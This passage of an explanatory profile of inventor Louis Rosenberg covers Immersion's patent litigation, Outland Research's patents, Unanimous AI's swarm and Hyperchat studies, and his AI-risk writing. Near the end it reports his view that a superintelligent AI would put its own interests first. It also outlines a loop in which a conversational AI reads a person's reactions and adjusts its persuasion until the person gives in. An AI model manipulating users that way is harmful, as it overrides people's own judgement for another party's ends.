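Microsoft, one of the two defendants, settled in mid-2003 for $26 million and received a licence and a stake in Immersion, according to Neowin's *Court rules against Sony in Immersion patent case*. In September 2004 a jury found that Sony, the other defendant, had infringed both patents and awarded Immersion $82.0 million (Jenkins, 2004, *Immersion Wins Sony DualShock Patent Infringement Suit*). The following March the court entered a judgment of about $90 million and banned US sales of the PlayStation and PlayStation 2. It put the ban on hold during the appeal, so the consoles could stay on sale, according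 to Pinsent Masons' *PlayStation ban in US Sony fined 90 million*.

Sony also tried to overturn the verdict by arguing that Immersion had hidden crucial information. Judge Claudia Wilken rejected the argument, and Pinsent Masons reported that she did not find Sony's witness credible. The companies settled in March 2007.

Accounts of the final sum differ. *Immersion v. Sony*, an encyclopedia article, says Sony paid $97.2 million plus royalties. Law360's *Tactile feedback man-machine interface device*, a page of headlines about the case, calls it a $150 million settlement. The larger figure may include royalties, which would explain the difference. Either way, the case brought in many times what Immersion had earned in total before its listing.

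Rosenberg's part in the suit was probably small. His term on the board ran until the 2002 annual meeting, so he was most likely still a director when the suit began, but other people ran the company. He may be more closely connected to some later cases. Tom's Guide's *Immersion Sues Motorola Over Haptic Feedback Patent* describes a suit over a different family of patents, on touchpads, and Rosenberg may well be among the inventors on those. Immersion later sued Apple in 2016, Meta in 2022 and Valve in 2023.

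### The "patent troll" charge

Because of these suits, critics have called Immersion a "patent troll", a company that makes money by demanding payment for patents instead of making products. In 1999, before the suits, Immersion told investors that licensing to manufacturers was the most effective way to spread its technology, and that it also supplied them with designs, software, processors and engineering help.

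The company's side of this argument is stronger for the years under Rosenberg. In August 1999, 21 of its 50 full-time employees worked in research and development, and most of its income came from things it made. The charge is harder to dismiss for the later company. It won its largest known award with patents it had bought, its legal head became chief executive in 2021, and by 2023 it had only 14 employees. Still, the inventors of the Sony patents had worked for a business that Immersion took over whole, which is different from buying patents from strangers.

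As of 2026, Immersion is still listed on Nasdaq. Its *Investor FAQs* gives the company's headquarters as Aventura, Florida. Eric Singer has been chief executive since 2023.

### Outland Research

Rosenberg's next company, Outland Research, produced patents on a wide range of gadgets. His biography dates its founding to 2004, while other accounts date it to 2002. The patents do not show which is correct, since the earliest filing among those Google later acquired is from October 2005. By then he had joined Cal Poly, so he did much of this inventing while teaching there.

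*Google picks up hardware and media patents from Outland Research*, a 2011 blog post, describes 12 granted US patents and two applications. Most concern phones and music players. One player shuffles its songs when the user shakes it, and another picks music to suit the weather, the user's schedule or heart rate. Another patent covers a device that marks a reader's place in an e-book when the reader looks away. A 2006 filing describes a system in which a broadcaster suggests a song to a group of listeners, counts their votes and plays it only if the group accepts. This voting is a simple form of the group decision-making that Rosenberg took up at Unanimous AI eight years later.

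The location-based reminder, which he filed in June 2006, is a good example of how these patents work. According to its abstract:

1. The user draws an area on a map or aerial image and attaches a reminder to it.
2. The phone tracks its own position and gives an alert when the user enters or leaves the area.
3. The user then decides what happens next: end the reminder, delay it, or have it return only after leaving the area and coming back.
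4. The user can also ask for a "last chance" alert on the way out.

Someone could draw a line around a supermarket, for instance, and ask for a last reminder about milk before leaving. The abstract is only a summary, and the claims set the legal limits, but the abstract shows that the idea of a reminder tied to a place was not new. Xybernaut, a maker of wearable computers, had filed a broader patent in 2000 that also let people leave messages for others at a location. Rosenberg's addition seems to be mainly in steps 3 and 4.

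Outland's AR media player, from January 2007, is a music player with a see-through display worn on the head. It changes the brightness or colour of the wearer's surroundings in time with the music. The patent distinguishes this from augmented reality, with some reason, since the changes do not have to line up with anything the wearer sees.

Google most likely bought selected patents from Outland Research in 2011, although Rosenberg's biography says he sold Google the company. Patent office records show that Outland transferred a set of patents to Google on 1 August 2011, but the blog post notes that Google left others behind, including some related to search. A buyer of the whole company would normally have got them all. The post also describes Rosenberg as a Cal Poly professor on leave who was by then working mostly as a screenwriter, so Outland may have had little business left to buy.

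### How many patents?

Unanimous AI credits Rosenberg with more than 300 patents. That is possible, but the number of separate inventions must be much smaller, because one invention can lead to many patents. An applicant can file follow-up applications that reuse the original description with new claims. Immersion's 2002 touchpad patent, for example, was followed by four more with the same title between 2009 and 2011. Foreign patent offices also grant their own patents for the same invention. The European Patent Office, for example, granted Goldenberg and Rosenberg (2003) in August 2012.

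Pending applications are a different matter, since they may never become patents. The evidence for each of his companies looks like this:

| Company | What the records show | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion | More than 270 issued patents worldwide, according to its annual report for 2004 | How many name Rosenberg, since the total covers all inventors and the companies Immersion bought |
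| Outland Research | 12 US patents and two applications among those that went to Google | How many more Outland kept |
| Unanimous AI | US patents still being granted in 2026 | How many of the 300 they account for |

If the figure of 300 is right, a large part of it probably comes from Immersion, where follow-up patents kept appearing long after Rosenberg left. The figure almost certainly includes foreign patents, so it should not be read as 300 US patents or 300 inventions. Rosenberg is the inventor or a co-inventor, but the companies own most of the patents.

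Rosenberg's own page also gives him an h-index of 132, which requires 132 documents with at least 132 citations each. He has written far too few academic papers for that, with a gap of about seven years before 2015, so the figure must include patents, which Google Scholar lists alongside papers. Patents collect citations differently because applicants and examiners have to cite earlier patents that bear on a new one, and a large patent family can receive the same citation many times. His h-index is a reasonable sign that later inventors worked in the same areas, but it cannot be compared with that of a scientist who mainly writes papers.

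## Unanimous AI and Rosenberg's writing on AI risk

Rosenberg founded Unanimous AI in 2014. According to a summary on Slashdot, the company wanted to find out whether people can "swarm" as some animals do, and whether that makes a group smarter than its members. Rosenberg connects this work to his warnings about AI.

### How Swarm AI works

When a honeybee colony looks for a new home, no single bee decides. Scouts support rival sites, and the colony settles on one when its support passes a threshold. The company's first method, Swarm AI, does something similar with people at their own computers:

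1. Everyone sees the same question, a puck in the centre of the screen and a target for each possible answer.
2. Each person moves a magnet with a mouse or touchscreen to pull the puck towards an answer, and can change direction at any time.
3. The software compares how people move their magnets, estimates how strongly each person holds their view and weights their pull accordingly.
4. The puck moves, people react to where it is going, and the software recalculates.
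5. When the puck reaches a target, that is the group's answer. This usually takes less than a minute.

If the answers are ranges of numbers, the software can also work out a more exact estimate from F, the force that the group applied towards each answer:

weight of an answer = F² / (sum of F² for all answers)

estimate = sum of (weight × midpoint of the range)

For example, one group of doctors was split between a 0–5% and a 5–25% chance that a patient had pneumonia, ranges with midpoints of 2.5% and 15%. If the group pulled 1.5 times as hard towards the higher range, the weights are about 0.31 and 0.69, and the estimate is about 11%. The software's figure was 11.1%.

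### The Kentucky Derby and other forecasts

Swarm AI became known through the 2016 Kentucky Derby, which TechRepublic reporter Hope Reese had challenged the company to predict. Its volunteers picked the first four horses in the right order, at odds of 540 to 1. According to Digital Trends, Rosenberg said that nobody in the group had picked all four alone. In its press release, *Swarm A.I. Correctly Predicts the Kentucky Derby*, the company also said that its users had beaten experts at predicting the Oscars and had picked college football games with 70% accuracy against the spread, the handicap that bookmakers use to make a game roughly even.

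Some predictions were wrong. Users predicted that the Carolina Panthers would play the New England Patriots in Super Bowl 50, according to Emerj, but the Patriots did not reach the game. In 2017 the company tried the Derby again, with racing experts and an official partnership with the racetrack. Its top three picks finished fourth, eighth and tenth, as Morris (2017) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, and its fourth choice won. In *Swarming the Kentucky Derby*, the company pointed out that the swarm had still named two of the first four horses, while the individual experts had named an average of 1.6.

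The odds make the 2016 success look less remarkable. Racetrack payouts depend on how much money people bet on each result, so a payout of 540 to 1 means quite a few people had bet on that exact order. The 2017 order would have paid about 76,000 to 1. The swarm did well when the favourites won and badly otherwise. Separating skill from luck would require a full list of the company's forecasts, which press coverage of the successes does not provide.

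### The chest X-ray study

A study of pneumonia diagnosis offers better evidence. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) tested Swarm AI on 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke with one to 23 years of experience. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*. Most of the 19 authors were academics, but Rosenberg and at least two others worked for Unanimous AI.

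The radiologists looked at chest X-rays from 50 patients with symptoms of pneumonia. Twenty had the disease, which the researchers established from the original X-ray, follow-up scans, treatment and recovery. The radiologists worked in one group of seven and one of six. For each X-ray, they estimated the probability of pneumonia first individually and then as a swarm, without talking to each other.

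The researchers also ran two AI models, CheXNet and CheXMax, on the same X-rays. CheXMax was a version of CheXNet they had retrained on better data. In the table, sensitivity is the share of pneumonia cases a method detects, and specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia it correctly clears.

| Method | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average radiologist | 76% | 64% | 85% |
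| Majority vote of radiologists | 80% | 63% | 92% |
| Swarm | 84% | 70% | 93% |
| CheXNet | 70% | 45% | 87% |
| CheXMax | 82% | 90% | 77% |
| CheXMax and swarm combined | 91% | 88% | 93% |

The average radiologist's sensitivity and specificity come from combining the figures for the two groups, because the paper's own combined figures do not match the separate group figures.

The swarms clearly did better than the average radiologist, but much of that gain comes from pooling opinions in any form. Averaging each group's separate estimates gave 40 correct answers out of 50, and the swarms got 42. The second look may also have helped, since the radiologists had already studied each X-ray once. The study had no control in which they reconsidered their answers alone.

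The combination worked because the two methods made different mistakes. CheXMax raised too many false alarms, while the swarms missed more cases. The researchers let CheXMax decide the 30 clearer cases and gave the swarms the 20 that it was least sure about. Two swarms judged each of these, which made 40 diagnoses. They overruled CheXMax 11 times and were right 10 times. Over 100 diagnoses, that raises CheXMax's score from 82 to 91. (The paper gives 92% in one place, but its table agrees with 91%.)

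Patel and colleagues acknowledged that 50 X-rays is a very small test and that pneumonia may be too simple a diagnosis to need a swarm. They had no separate set of X-rays to test their rule for passing on cases, although the gain remained when they varied the number passed on within a fairly wide range. They did not report how an ordinary vote of the radiologists would have done on the same 20 cases. Since the vote had nearly the same specificity as the swarm, it might have produced most of the benefit.

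### From pucks to conversation

People using Swarm AI can only choose from a fixed list of answers and cannot explain their choice. In 2023 the company introduced conversational swarm intelligence, which it calls Hyperchat AI, so that large groups could talk instead. Its platform for this is Thinkscape.

Conversation works best among about four to seven people, because in a larger group everyone gets less time to speak. Rosenberg took his solution from schools of fish. Each fish responds only to its neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so a change of direction spreads through the whole school. People cannot follow several conversations at once, so Hyperchat AI uses AI agents to connect them. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, describe the steps:

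1. The software divides the group into subgroups of four or five people and adds an AI agent to each.
2. The agent follows the conversation and picks out proposed answers, the reasons for them and how confident people seem.
3. A central program keeps track of what each subgroup has heard. It chooses a point that is new to a subgroup and challenges the majority view there, and the local agent raises it.
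4. People accept the point or argue against it, and the agents can carry their replies to other subgroups.
5. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, estimates from each person's messages which answer they support and how strongly.
6. When time runs out, the software combines these estimates into the group's answer.

For a basketball game, the group had to choose which team would beat the spread and whether to risk 10 or 20 points on it. The software then calculated:

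score = −2 × (support for A, 20 points) − 1 × (support for A, 10 points) + 1 × (support for B, 10 points) + 2 × (support for B, 20 points)

If support is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in that order, the score is −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.7, so the group picks team B. A score within 0.08 of zero counts as a toss-up.

Nobody casts a vote, so the result depends on how well the language model interprets what people say. Someone who sounds certain adds more support to the 20-point option than someone who hesitates, which improves the result only if confident people tend to be right.

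*Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) describes an early test in which 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. The group's answer was within 12% of the correct number. The average individual was off by 55%, a survey average by 25% and the AI model GPT-4 by 42%. The test used a single jar and a 2023 model, so it provides little evidence of how such groups compare with AI today. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports a fantasy football study in which groups of 25 to 30 did better than 66% of people who made their choices in a survey.

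### The group IQ study

The company's best-known claim is that Hyperchat AI gave ordinary groups an IQ of 128. The figure comes from *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), which used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Thirty-five people took the test alone and got 45.7% right on average, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. Other groups of about 35, divided into subgroups of five, had up to four minutes to discuss each question and got 80.5% right.

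The researchers set the average individual's IQ at 100 and converted the group score with the usual formula:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

They also simulated a vote by drawing random subgroups from the people who had worked alone. The vote got 64.1% right, equivalent to an IQ of 115. Discussion therefore seems to have helped more than just counting answers. The groups' gain over individuals was largest on the harder half of the test, where individuals got 29.5% right and groups got 70.1%.

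The study does not show that the AI agents caused the improvement. On a puzzle with one correct answer, a person who sees the pattern can often explain it to the others, and this might work just as well in an ordinary chat. A better comparison would be with separate subgroups that talked without the agents and then voted. The IQ of 128 is also relative to 35 paid volunteers, not the general population.

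### Sports forecasting in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues published *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*. Groups of about 24 baseball fans spent five minutes discussing each of 59 games. If the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs, the researchers called the forecast "high confidence". These forecasts were 78% accurate, while the betting odds implied 57%.

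The 78% covers only 27 games. In the other 32, the groups were right 41% of the time, below the 53% implied by the odds. Overall, the groups made 34 correct forecasts out of 59, or 58%, against about 55% implied by the odds. A difference that small could easily be chance. Schumann and colleagues suggest that a low-confidence forecast is a useful sign to bet on the other team, which is possible but needs testing on new games.

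The researchers could have done this in the 2026 basketball study, but they did not report results by confidence. Groups of 25 to 30 fans picked 31 of 50 games correctly against the spread, or 62%. This is a good result, since a bettor at the usual odds needs about 52% to break even, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Accuracy rose to 68% when the researchers left out the 12 games with the least conversation. They had divided games at the average amount of conversation in the baseball study, but here they cut off the lowest quarter. Unless they chose the new cutoff in advance, the 62% is the safer figure.

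Schumann, Bader and colleagues (November 2026) used a stronger design in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*. They tested an AI agent that searches the web when it detects a gap in a group's knowledge and then shares what it finds. Groups of four or five baseball fans made forecasts with and without the agent, and the researchers randomly chose which groups had it for each question. With the agent, accuracy at picking winners rose from 60% to 76%, but accuracy at predicting the total number of runs did not improve (41% with the agent, 45% without).

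Schumann and colleagues think the agent helps only people who already know something about the task, because the fans seemed to be guessing about runs. This explanation is reasonable, but the difference between the two kinds of question was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The study also tested something different from the earlier ones, because its agent brought in new information, while the agents in the IQ study only passed on what other people had said.

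All of these studies have authors from Unanimous AI, so none of them is an independent test. Ganesh Mani of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote the IQ study and the three sports studies from 2025 and 2026. They list no outside funder, so Unanimous AI probably paid for them. Carnegie Mellon also took part in a 2025 brainstorming study, in which people preferred Thinkscape to an ordinary text chat.

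### The company in late 2026

Unanimous AI now sells Thinkscape for conversations by text, voice or video among up to 250 people. On its page *Hyperchat AI*, the company says its users range from Fortune 500 companies to the US Air Force.

On 2 December 2026, Unanimous AI announced Thinkscape All-Hands, a product for human resources departments. In its press release, *Thinkscape All-Hands Allows HR Leaders to Do the Impossible* (2026), the company promises productive real-time conversations with an "entire workforce". At a large employer, that would involve far more people than the published tests described here, the largest of which had about 240. Employees may also be less frank than anonymous sports fans when software is analysing their opinions for their employer.

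### Superintelligence as an alien arrival

Rosenberg's books run from *Upgrade* (2012) to *Our Next Reality* (2024), which he wrote with Alvin Wang Graylin. In *Arrival Mind* (2020), he compares the creation of a superintelligent AI to the arrival of an alien species. He made the same comparison in a TEDxKC talk, which Startland News covered, and in a Big Think article that Outlook India quoted.

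In a 2022 column for VentureBeat and a November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, Rosenberg argued that people would be terrified if a spaceship were heading for Earth, yet are calm about an alien mind that will come from a laboratory. He considers the laboratory mind more dangerous because it will know humans thoroughly from the start, and he calls this mismatch the "arrival-mind paradox". He rejects the idea that training on human data will make an AI humanlike, since developers are training these systems "to know humans, not to be human".

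In the essay, he predicted that AI would probably be both superintelligent and sentient by 2040. By sentient, he meant that it would have subjective experiences and a will of its own. He did not expect larger language models to be enough and thought it would take a new design, perhaps one based on Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. In this theory, the sense of self arises because the brain keeps a model of what it is paying attention to and treats that model as a person with intentions.

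The weakest step in Rosenberg's argument is his claim that such an AI would put its own interests first, which he bases on how every known intelligent creature behaves. But those creatures all evolved to survive, and he also argues that artificial minds will be profoundly different from biological ones. If so, animals are a poor guide to an AI's goals. His point about knowledge does not depend on this claim, since an AI that understands people very well could be dangerous when pursuing almost any goal, including its owner's.

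Rosenberg's proposals have become stricter. In 2022 he wrote that nobody could stop AI from becoming more powerful, and he called for regulation and for humans to stay involved in decisions. By late 2023 he wanted a worldwide ban on research that pushes AI towards sentience until people know how to make it safe.

### The AI manipulation problem

Rosenberg's other main warning applies to AI with no will of its own. A conversational AI can work as a feedback loop:

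1. The AI tries to persuade a person of something.
2. It senses the reaction from the person's words, voice or face.
3. It works out which tactics are succeeding and adjusts its approach.
4. It repeats this until the person is persuaded.

An AI salesperson, unlike an ordinary advertisement, could change its pitch in response to a customer's reactions. If it noticed that a customer was worried about the price of a car, it could start talking about monthly payments instead. Rosenberg, drawing on his experience with AR, thinks the danger of such manipulation will grow when people wear devices that track their reactions all day. His short film *Privacy Lost* (2023) is about this kind of manipulation. He wants governments to outlaw AI systems designed to manipulate their users.

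Hyperchat AI has a similar loop. It tracks what people believe and how they react to challenges, then selects the arguments most likely to affect them. The important differences are that the arguments come from other participants and the software is not meant to favour any particular answer. But an employer or other customer would have to trust that nobody had changed the selection rule, because people in one subgroup cannot see which arguments the software has held back.

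### Are smarter groups a safer path?

Rosenberg argues that people should use AI to strengthen human intelligence instead of replacing it. *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind*, a guest post about combining human and artificial intelligence, opens with the alien warning. *Collective Superintelligence* (2025) presents conversational swarms as a way for human groups to become superintelligent. He favours this approach because a system made of people would keep human values and interests at its centre, whereas a machine might have goals of its own.

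Rosenberg's company sells this approach, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He is open about it, and the 2022 column identifies him as the head of Unanimous AI. The interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the evidence, most of which comes from his company.

That evidence supports the more modest claim that groups can do better than their average member on puzzles, diagnoses and some forecasts. To be an alternative to superintelligent machines, groups would have to compete with them on much harder problems, which none of these studies tests. Better human groups also would not stop anyone else from building the machines, so Rosenberg's argument depends on the restrictions he calls for as well as on his technology.
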